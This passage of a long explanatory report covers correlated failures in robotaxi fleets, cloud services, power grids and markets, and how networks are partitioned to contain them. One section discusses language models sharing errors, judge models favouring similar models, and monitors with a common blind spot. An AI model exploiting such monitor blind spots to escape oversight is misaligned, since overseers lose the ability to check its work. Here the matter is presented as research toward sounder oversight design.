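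Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 does not give a failure rate either, because a car that waited three minutes at a dark signal and then crossed it could appear in both figures. Other stops were unrelated to dark signals, and Waymo gives congested merges and stationary traffic ahead as examples. The company also argues that some cars recorded as needing help might have moved off without it.

Waymo reports that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving away by itself. That figure includes both two-minute and half-hour stops. Even if every stop had lasted only two minutes, they would total 53 hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators the company has per car.

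The city counted 42 incidents, compared with six from the same sources the previous Saturday. The count of 42 is certainly too low, because city staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, once delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes.

### How a support queue grows

A hypothetical example shows how quickly remote assistants can fall behind. Suppose 60 assistants each handle one request a minute. On a normal day, 40 requests arrive each minute, so cars seldom wait. If a blackout raises the rate to 90 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 requests every minute.

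The queue now grows by 30 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, the assistants have answered 1,200 requests, working as fast as before, but 600 more are waiting. Each new car that asks for help stands in the road for 10 minutes before its request reaches an assistant.

The delay continues after the surge ends. If requests drop back to 40 a minute, the assistants can clear only 20 waiting requests a minute, so the backlog takes another half hour to disappear. This may partly explain why the reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended the service.

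The surge can come from growth in the fleet, even if each car requests help no more often than before. If every car sends one request every ten minutes, a fleet of 400 produces 40 a minute and a fleet of 900 produces 90. A rule that was harmless in the smaller fleet then overwhelms the desk in the larger one. This is consistent with Waymo's explanation that its confirmation requests dated from its early deployment.

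An operator has three ways to keep the queue short:

- Cut the requests. If each car asks half as often, 45 requests arrive each minute, and the 60 assistants can keep up.
- React sooner. If the operator brings requests back to 40 a minute after five minutes instead of twenty, only 150 are waiting, and they clear in under eight minutes.
- Add staff. Matching the surge takes 30 more assistants, who would have little to do on most days.

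Waymo's two software changes match the first two options. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, favours more capacity. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. An earthquake would be harder to handle than the blackout, because it could increase requests for many reasons at once and also damage the network that carries them.

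### Wuhan and earlier stoppages

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 stopped cars and reports that police knew of no injuries. The commentary in 凤凰网 puts the number at 80 to 100 and adds that some other vehicles hit them from behind. Baidu suspended its service in the city the next day.

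By early September, five months after the stoppage, Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor the repairs, though FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese news site, reported that cars were back in some outlying districts. A city transport official had promised on 2 April that the findings would be made public. Police called the stoppage a "system failure", a term that covers many possible causes. A passenger whose account appears in FintecDaily read on the car's screen that the driving system had a fault, then heard from customer service that the network had failed. 凤凰网 names no source for its claim, mentioned earlier, that the cars lost their cloud connection.

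The number of cars that stopped is weak evidence of the cause. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, so only about a tenth of them stopped. If every car lost its connection and responded the same way, most of the fleet must have been parked at the time. A fault in one server, one area of the phone network or one software version would also explain a partial stoppage. All of these would be common causes, but each would need a different repair.

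In a smaller stoppage in August 2023, about ten robotaxis run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, stalled together in San Francisco's North Beach district. California regulators had approved a large expansion of robotaxi service in the city the day before. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network. If so, the cars' shared weak point was a network that Cruise did not run and that thousands of festival visitors were also using. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit later that year for a different reason, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

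Repairing one shared weakness leaves the others in place. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another pause on 18 November, when cars stopped at flooded streets. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after a single car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, because it had to assume that the others could make the same mistake.

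### Why a spare unit helps less than expected

A backup can lose most of its benefit if even a small share of failures have a common cause that disables both the main system and the backup. The CrowdStrike and AWS outages were common-cause failures that hit many unrelated companies at once.

Suppose a robot has two computers, either of which can steer it, and each has a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given trip. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on one trip in a million:

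0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each computer's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a flaw in their common software. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The remaining failures are independent and coincide with a probability of 0.00095², or about 0.0000009. The total is about 0.000051, so both computers fail together about fifty times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

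A third identical computer would lower the total only from 51 to 50 per million trips, because it would nearly eliminate independent failures that happen to coincide but not shared failures. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% would lower the total to about 11 per million with just two computers. An engineer who has money for one improvement should therefore look for what the computers share before buying another.

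The 5% is hard to measure. In a million trips, each computer would fail about 1,000 times, and only about 50 of those failures would affect both. After 10,000 trips, an operator would expect ten failures of each computer but would probably have seen no joint failure.

### Why a larger fleet does not average out shared failures

Operators of large fleets benefit from averaging. If each of 10,000 robots has a 1% chance of being out of service on a given day, about 100 will be out, and a repair team can plan for that number. Averaging works only if the failures are mostly independent.

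Let p be the chance that any one robot is out of service, n the number of robots, and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two. A correlation of 0 means that one robot's failure gives no information about another's, and 1 means that they always fail together. The share of the fleet out of service then has the variance

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The formula comes from adding n variances of p(1 − p), one for each robot, and n(n − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair of robots, then dividing by n². As the fleet grows, (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero but ρ does not change, so the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ.

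The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical swing from day to day. The table shows it as a number of robots, for p = 1%.

| Robots in fleet | Average out of service | Typical swing if ρ = 0 | Typical swing if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 223 |

Even with a typical swing of 223 robots, almost every day can look ordinary. The same correlation arises if a common cause stops all 10,000 robots about one day in 2,000 and they fail independently on every other day. The operator could then go more than five years seeing only days with about 95 robots out of service.

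Bank regulators account for such rare days with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In this example, an average of about 6% of the fleet is out of service on the worst 1% of days. If failures were independent, the average would be about 1.3%. As the fleet grew, that figure would fall towards 1%, while the 6% would hardly change.

In their common-shock theorem (number 2.4 in their monograph), Nagaraj and Lee conclude that expected shortfall in a fleet of AI agents that share one underlying model has a minimum that holds however large the fleet grows. Dividing the fleet into compartments can limit contagion, but it does not lower this minimum. Lowering it requires preventing the shared failure or removing the shared dependence.

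A larger fleet is a more attractive target if an attack costs the same whether it affects 100 agents or 10,000, but the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents. Nagaraj and Lee show that the minimum rises with fleet size under these conditions. Nobody has yet measured the correlation in a working fleet of agents.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

The obvious way to remove a shared software flaw is to write the software more than once. If three teams each write a program from the same specification and the machine follows the majority of the outputs, two correct programs override one team's mistake. The benefit depends on how often two teams' programs fail on the same input.

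Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

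Six of the 27 programs made no errors, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

Some programmers had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Using separate teams cannot entirely prevent such shared failures, because a case that is hard for one careful programmer is often hard for another.

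Diversity did reduce failures in the experiment, though the result is sometimes remembered as proof that diversity does not work. By the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If three programs picked at random had voted, at least two of them would have failed on about 37, a nineteenfold improvement. Independent failures would have brought the number down to about 1, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30. The programs were small and written by students, so these factors may not carry over to a robotaxi's software.

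Diversity also has to cover whatever the machines share. If half of Waymo's cars had run a different driving program during the blackout, they would still have met the same dark signals. If that program had sent as many requests to the same assistants, the queue would have been just as long.

### Language models share mistakes too

A company that runs AI agents can easily get a second program by using a model from another developer. But many developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models may learn the same errors.

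*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

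*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, with mistakes growing more similar as models become more capable. It also reports that a model judging other models' answers tends to favour models similar to itself. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the exact figures are out of date. The trend is still a reason not to assume that better models will make a mixed team more independent.

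Correlated errors can make a second model much less effective as a reviewer. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and the company investigates every disagreement. If the errors are independent and the wrong answers random, the models give the same wrong answer to about 0.33% of questions, so the second model exposes 97% of the first one's errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure) and the models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they share a wrong answer on 3.3% of questions, and the second model exposes only 67% of the first one's errors.

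That is still much better than having no reviewer. Shared errors might also explain why factual accuracy slipped in the mixed chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, although they did not isolate shared errors as the cause.

Adding reviewers also has limits. Nagaraj and Lee derive a minimum for monitoring that mirrors the one for failures: if all the monitors share a blind spot, another monitor of the same kind does not remove it. A company that wants to check a fact, such as whether a depot is open, may benefit more from a program that looks it up in the depot's records than from a third language model.

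## What have investigations of large automated networks found?

Baidu had still not explained the Wuhan stoppage five months later, but investigators have reconstructed several larger failures minute by minute. Four are especially well documented: the US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. In each, at least one automatic control worked as designed and made the failure worse.

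### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US shares had already dropped more than 4% when the main indexes lost another 5% to 6% within minutes, then regained it almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces this to one large order. At 2:32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

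High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Their trades raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, and the program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. For example, if volume rises from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, a program that aims to sell 9% of the volume raises its target from 4,500 to 9,000, even if the same contracts are going back and forth. The firm sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, when it had once needed more than five hours to sell that many.

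By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. That is a long time for programs that trade in thousandths of a second, and it gave other buyers a chance to place orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the original program kept selling for several more minutes.

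Individual shares had no such shared pause. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check the data. These stops protected each firm but together removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders were then matched with one-cent bids, which dealers post as placeholders when they do not want to trade. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, reports that orders for those shares went to other exchanges, possibly with fewer buyers. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover.

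Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 pm, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. CFTC and SEC staff concluded that a pause can restore order, but regulators have to consider linked markets together. They also wanted clearer rules on cancelling trades, because buyers stay away if they don't know which trades will stand. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee later agreed that the five-second pause had worked, but warned that it might be too short after major news.

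Exchanges now pause trading in individual shares too. Under the rules described in the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), trading in a share stops for five minutes if its best quote stays at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds. These pauses have also caused problems. There were more than 1,000 of them on 24 August 2015, and Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* attributes about 85% to one group of products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Such a fund is hard to price when trading in the shares it holds has stopped, and one SEC commissioner asked whether trading in the fund should then stop as well.

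### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but its customers spent days repairing the computers that crashed. The company's Falcon sensor runs in the core of Windows and regularly receives small files that describe suspicious activity to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a type of file that called for 21 values when the sensor's code supplied only 20.

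This fault caused no crashes for months because earlier files accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never tried to read it. On 19 July, a new file required the sensor to check that value. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had also accepted anything as the 21st value, and the program that checked files before release was written as if the sensor supplied all 21.

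Two protective features made the crash worse. Windows halts the whole computer if software in its core reads memory incorrectly, because carrying on could corrupt data. The Falcon sensor loads early in every startup so that malicious software cannot get in first. Computers that restarted therefore usually loaded the same file and crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems entered such loops.

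Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, and Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. But most of the computers caught in a restart loop crashed before they could download a correction, so somebody had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file. At 15 minutes per computer, 8 million repairs would keep 1,000 people working full time for a year. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of sensors were online again on 24 July and about 99%, roughly the normal level, on 29 July.

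CrowdStrike added a check on the number of values and another that prevents the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also promised broader tests, outside reviews, staged releases and more control for customers over when they receive new files.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) finds no single cause and describes the event as the first blackout resulting from excessive voltage.

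In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, while a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces it and raises the voltage. A grid therefore needs plants that absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. Many Spanish wind and solar plants instead absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts (MW) would absorb only 10 units at 50 MW, even if the voltage was rising. Some conventional plants also absorbed less than they should have.

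That morning, power and voltage had begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that damped the swings, but it left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The Spanish operator had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the swings. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

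Plants with an output of 355 MW disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces a second after that. Plants disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment, but many of these had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage at the remaining plants. The process resembles an overload cascade. The panel found that many protection settings did not match the rules or the needs of the grid, so better settings might have kept some plants connected.

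As the plants disconnected, the grid ran short of power and its frequency fell. Automatic systems responded by disconnecting pumps and then customers. This is the right response to a shortage, but it tends to raise the voltage because the lines then carry less power. The panel concluded that these disconnections could not have stopped a blackout caused by high voltage.

Similar disconnections had helped in July 2021, when a fire in southern France led to Spain and Portugal being separated from the European grid and left short of power. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, traced that incident to poor communication between the emergency services and the grid operator, and found no fault in how the grid was run or planned.

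In 2025, the boundary with France stopped the failure from spreading. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and apart from a brief disruption near the French border, the rest of Europe saw no significant disturbance. Power Peak Digest reports that the Portuguese grid was fully restored at 00:22, after almost 12 hours, and the Spanish grid at 04:00, after about 15½ hours.

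The panel recommended that plants respond to changes in voltage, that their owners correct the protection settings, and that operators watch more closely for swings. It also called for tests of the plants that restart a dead grid, and for automatic defences that can handle fast changes in voltage. All of this is possible with existing technology.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS rents computing power to other companies. At 11:48 pm on 19 October 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region could no longer find the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) reports that the software that maintains these addresses had erased DynamoDB's.

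A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the servers behind each address. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one copy is lost. That night, one Enactor fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the DynamoDB address, another Enactor had installed a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor overwrote it with the old plan. The other Enactor, which was deleting outdated plans, then deleted this one too and left the address empty. None of the Enactors could then install a new plan, and staff had to repair the record by hand.

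The address worked again by 2:25 am, but the outage lasted almost 12 hours longer. To start virtual machines for customers, AWS needs a current lease, or temporary registration, for each physical server. The software that renews these leases relies on DynamoDB, and many leases expired while the database was down. When the database returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before it could finish. It put them back in the queue and soon stopped making progress, which AWS calls congestive collapse.

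If the software can renew 100 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes, it can handle 500 waiting servers. With 10,000 waiting, nearly every attempt expires in the queue, and if the software still spends time on expired attempts, it may complete no renewals in time. A late renewal is useless, unlike a late answer from one of Waymo's remote assistants, which still frees a car.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am, engineers limited new requests and began restarting some of the machines that manage the leases, which cleared their queues. All leases were active again by 5:28.

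Automatic health checks caused the next problem. New virtual machines were starting before their network settings arrived, so the checks sometimes found them unreachable and took them out of service. When the next check succeeded, the machines were put back. This constant switching slowed the checks, and the delays triggered another safeguard that removed working capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am, which stopped the connection errors it had caused. Most services had recovered by 2:20 pm, about 14½ hours after the outage began.

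The AWS support site switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because the system that holds account details sent it invalid responses. The site's designers had allowed for no response from that system. The invalid responses did more harm than that would have, as was also the case with the wrong messages sent to the robots at the crossing.

Virtual machines that were already running kept working, and most of the damage stayed within one region. However, some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift rely on a login service in Northern Virginia.

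AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, to test recovery from mass lease expiry, and to slow incoming work when queues grow.

### Controls that misread the situation

| Case | Trigger | Controls that made it worse | Brakes that worked | Recovery | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
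| Market crash, 2010 | One large automated sell order | Selling tied to volume; firms' separate pauses | Five-second pause in futures trading | Under half an hour | Pauses across linked markets; clear rules on cancelled trades |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A file that required a missing value | Windows halts; early loading of the sensor | Withdrawal of the file, for computers not yet affected | 97% in 6 days, 99% in 11 | Better checks and tests; staged releases |
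| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Rising voltage and the first plant disconnections | Plants' self-protection; disconnection of customers | Separation from France, for the rest of Europe | Almost 12 hours in Portugal, 15½ in Spain | Voltage control; better protection settings |
| AWS, 2025 | Two programs that together erased an address | Repeated lease renewals; health checks | Limits on requests, restarts, automatic removal turned off | 14½ hours | Limits on removals and incoming work |

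The harmful controls relied on signs that were misleading in these cases. High trading volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but in 2010 some of it came from the same firms trading with one another. A failed health check usually means a machine is broken, but at AWS many of the machines were only waiting for their network settings. Testing a control on a single broken machine would not reveal this weakness, because the control would respond correctly.

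### Are such accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time, so small failures can combine unexpectedly. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to pause or substitute another part, so the combined failure can spread before anybody understands it. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

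Perrow doubted that better safety measures could solve the problem, because each safety device adds parts that can interact with the others. Complex systems also need staff who are free to improvise, whereas tightly coupled ones need central control and drilled responses, and he thought an organisation could not have both. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, where an accident could be catastrophic, but thought people could make many other systems safer. He did not apply the argument to accidents in which one part fails and the damage follows a predictable path, which he called component failure accidents.

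Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that do dangerous, complex work with few serious accidents. These high-reliability organisations included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The researchers found that they can combine central control with improvisation by switching between the two. Orders on a carrier normally follow rank, but even a junior sailor who sees danger can stop a landing. Crews also train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes.

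It is unclear how far these examples answer Perrow's argument, because a carrier can wave off an aircraft and a controller can hold one in the air, which gives both some of the slack that tightly coupled systems lack. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the handling of US nuclear weapons, a case that should have favored the high-reliability view. He found a series of near accidents and concluded that Perrow's view explained them better.

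Of the four cases, the AWS outage best supports Perrow's argument. AWS ran three independent Enactors so that updates would continue if one failed, but running several made the clash possible. The market crash also fits his argument, because it happened without any part breaking. The most effective measure for stopping it added slack, which Perrow would have expected to make such a system safer.

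The CrowdStrike failure fits the high-reliability view better. It was close to a component failure accident, since a single mismatch crashed every computer in the same way. One test with a real 21st value would probably have exposed the mismatch. The update reached customers too fast for anyone to step in, but CrowdStrike had chosen that speed and could change it.

The Iberian blackout supports both views, but the high-reliability view somewhat more. Nobody could have intervened in the last 25 seconds, but the unsuitable protection settings, weak voltage control and manually operated reactors were there beforehand, and an organisation that looked hard for weaknesses could have found them.

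Experienced staff may matter most during recovery, when the automatic controls have already failed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* notes that AWS's summary did not explain why the repair took so long. The Register, a technology news site, blamed the departure of engineers who knew the systems well. This remains a press claim, but if it is right, it would support the high-reliability view even in the case that otherwise fits Perrow best.

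### What accident reports leave out

Investigators can easily see which warnings mattered because they know what happened. Before 19 July, the missing 21st value was one of many details in software that had worked for months, though it looks like an obvious mistake now. Hindsight tends to favour the high-reliability view because investigators can nearly always find a step that somebody could have taken. Showing that careful staff would have chosen that step in advance is much harder.

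Reports can also miss a cause. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and claimed that he had contributed to the 2010 crash. The regulators' report had not identified him. Digital Substation reports that the panel on the Iberian blackout could not fully reconstruct the swings because the grid had too few measuring devices.

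The people who know a system best often have a stake in the findings. AWS and CrowdStrike investigated their own failures. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said its planning assumed that power plants would meet their obligations. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), sponsored by the electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa, points instead to the small number of plants controlling voltage. ENTSO-E's panel included a member from Red Eléctrica, but experts from two unaffected operators led it, and it did not assign legal responsibility.

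Four accidents are also too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and they are a poor test of the two theories. The high-reliability view predicts that well-run organisations seldom have accidents, so a collection of accidents leaves out the best evidence for that view. To judge the five-second pause, a researcher would also need to know how often it triggered on other days and how often prices recovered without it.

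Reports of near misses could fill some of these gaps, but companies and regulators publish few of them. AWS commits to publishing summaries only of events with broad and significant effects. If an Enactor had overwritten a new plan with an old one but the next update had corrected it, customers would probably never have heard about it.

Official thresholds can also leave near misses unrecorded. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the panel's classification of the Iberian incident. The voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of its nominal level for 16 seconds, but the European scale records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The swings before the blackout did not count as violations either. If the grid had survived those 16 seconds, the scale would have recorded no voltage violation in Spain.

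## How are networks divided to contain failures?

In two of those four accidents, a boundary limited the damage. The Iberian blackout barely crossed into France, and most of the AWS outage stayed within one region. Engineers also build boundaries inside single computers, between the machines in a warehouse, and into the timetable for releasing updates.

Many of these designs follow principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, written when many people had to share one computer. The paper defines complete isolation as compartments between which neither information nor control can flow. Robots in a fleet can't work in complete isolation because they need jobs and maps from outside, so designers must decide what may cross each boundary.

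*Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, gives two rules that help contain failures. Least privilege gives every program and user only the access needed for the job, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Least common mechanism means that users share as few mechanisms as possible, because a shared mechanism is a possible path between them and a mistake in it can harm them all. The US government's catalogue of security controls, copied in myctrl.tools' *Least Common Mechanism*, still includes the second rule.

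The robot lawnmowers that IOActive tested all shared one login to the maker's server, which broke both the rule of least privilege and the rule of limiting sharing. Under least privilege, each mower's login would let it receive only its own commands, so an intruder who opened up one mower would gain access only to that mower. To reduce sharing, the maker could run a separate message server for each country, which would limit what an intruder could reach from any one server.

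Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to list what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly unnoticed. For dangerous actions, they recommend requiring two keys held by different people. If two employees had to approve any command to a whole fleet, someone with one stolen password could not stop every robot.

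### Inside one computer

Aircraft makers traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot, its own computer, so a fault in one function had few ways to reach another. But a large airliner could need as many as 50 processors, so designers began to run several functions on shared computers. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, explains that a faulty function on a shared computer might overwrite another's memory or take all the processor's time. Partitioning is meant to prevent this. Rushby's standard is that a fault should spread no more easily than if each function had its own processor and wires.

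Suppose a delivery robot uses one processor for its brakes and for a screen that shows advertisements. A small supervising program, the kernel, separates their memory as follows:

1. The kernel gives each program its own area of memory and records the areas in a set of tables.
2. Whenever a program reads or writes, a hardware component called the memory management unit checks the address against the tables.
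3. If the screen program tries to write in the braking program's area, the hardware blocks the attempt and hands control to the kernel.
4. When the screen program's turn ends, the kernel saves its working values and loads those of the braking program, which continues where it left off.

The kernel has to protect its own memory and the tables in the same way, or a faulty program could give itself more access.

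The kernel divides time with a timer. In one of Rushby's examples, a partition receives 20 milliseconds in every 100. If the screen program gets stuck in a loop, the timer interrupts it and the brake program still gets its turn. The brake program may have to wait 80 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 12 centimetres. Shorter turns would reduce the wait, but the kernel would spend more time switching between programs.

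Programs can also interfere with each other through a shared device. A stuck program might still hold the radio when its turn ends, or leave it in a state that the next program cannot use. Rushby therefore recommends a separate partition that controls the device and checks every request. He attributes the loss of the Clementine spacecraft to the lack of such a check. A software fault sent garbage to an attached device, which interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. Another spacecraft, Phobos I, was lost after keyboard input overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control program.

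Partitioning also reduces the amount of software that needs the strictest testing. Without it, the advertising software would have to meet the same standard as the brakes, because a fault in it could disable them. But partitioning does not help if the processor itself fails, since that stops every program on it, so the robot needs a second computer to handle that failure.

The aviation standard ARINC 653 defines how programs interact with a partitioned operating system, so a program written to the standard can run on different makers' systems. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, quotes a warning that complying with the standard does not guarantee robust partitioning.

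### Between machines

Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, the operator groups a plant's equipment into zones with similar security needs. Traffic between zones may pass only through defined connections, called conduits, which the operator can monitor and restrict.

In a warehouse, the robots might form one zone, the office computers another, and the emergency-stop equipment a third. The conduit from the office to the robots' dispatch server would carry only orders. Malicious code on an office computer could then send false orders, but it could not install software on a robot. The standards also grade the protection a zone needs, from level 1 against accidental misuse to level 4 against skilled attackers with ample resources, so the operator can spend more on protecting the emergency-stop equipment than the office computers.

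Zones greatly reduce the number of direct links. In an undivided network of 100 machines, 4,950 pairs can communicate directly. With five zones of 20 machines, only 950 pairs can, and the other 4,000 have to use a conduit. Even if every zone connects to every other, the operator has only ten conduits to guard.

This protection depends on all traffic between zones using the conduits. A technician's laptop that plugs into one zone after another bypasses them, and so does short-range radio, which carried the infection between robots in Darknavy's test. Machines inside a zone can still infect one another. The branching ratio also falls much less if the machines replace the links they lost.

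### Across a service

An operator can also divide the central servers that a fleet relies on. In a cell design, each cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own servers and data, and handles a fixed share of the customers. With four cells of equal size, a failure confined to one cell affects a quarter of the customers. The cells still share the part that directs each customer to the right cell, so engineers keep it as simple as possible.

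Assigning customers to overlapping groups of servers can further reduce the share of customers who lose service, without adding servers. Suppose a company has eight servers and gives each customer two of them. One customer's robot sends a malformed request that crashes one of its servers, then tries the other and crashes that too. If the company has divided the servers into four fixed pairs, every customer on that pair loses service.

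But eight servers can form 28 different pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). If the company spreads its customers evenly over all 28, few will share the faulty robot's pair.

| Effect on customers | Four fixed pairs | 28 overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lose both servers | 25% | 3.6% (1 in 28) |
| Lose one server | 0% | 42.9% (12 in 28) |
| Lose neither | 75% | 53.6% (15 in 28) |

The 43% of customers who lose one server keep their service only if their robots switch to the other. That adds 29% to the load on each of the six remaining servers. With only 20% spare capacity, the servers could fail in an overload cascade. Fixed pairs avoid this risk because customers who lose their pair have no other server to switch to. The company must also leave the faulty robot on its original pair, since moving it to working servers would crash those too.

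The advantage grows quickly with more servers. A hundred servers can be combined into about 75 million different groups of five, so hardly any two customers would have the same five. An attacker with many accounts could still reach all the servers. With eight servers assigned in pairs, four accounts would be enough under either arrangement if their pairs didn't overlap.

Neither arrangement prevents a common-cause failure if every server runs the same program. The software consultant Sam Newman, in *Understanding Progressive Collapse* (2026), points out that running the same code with two cloud providers still connects the two sites, because one bug can stop both. He describes how the British bank Monzo avoids this by running its main system on AWS and a much simpler stand-in, written separately with no shared code, on Google's cloud. The bank regularly directs some customers to the stand-in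 to check that it works.

### Cutting a failing connection

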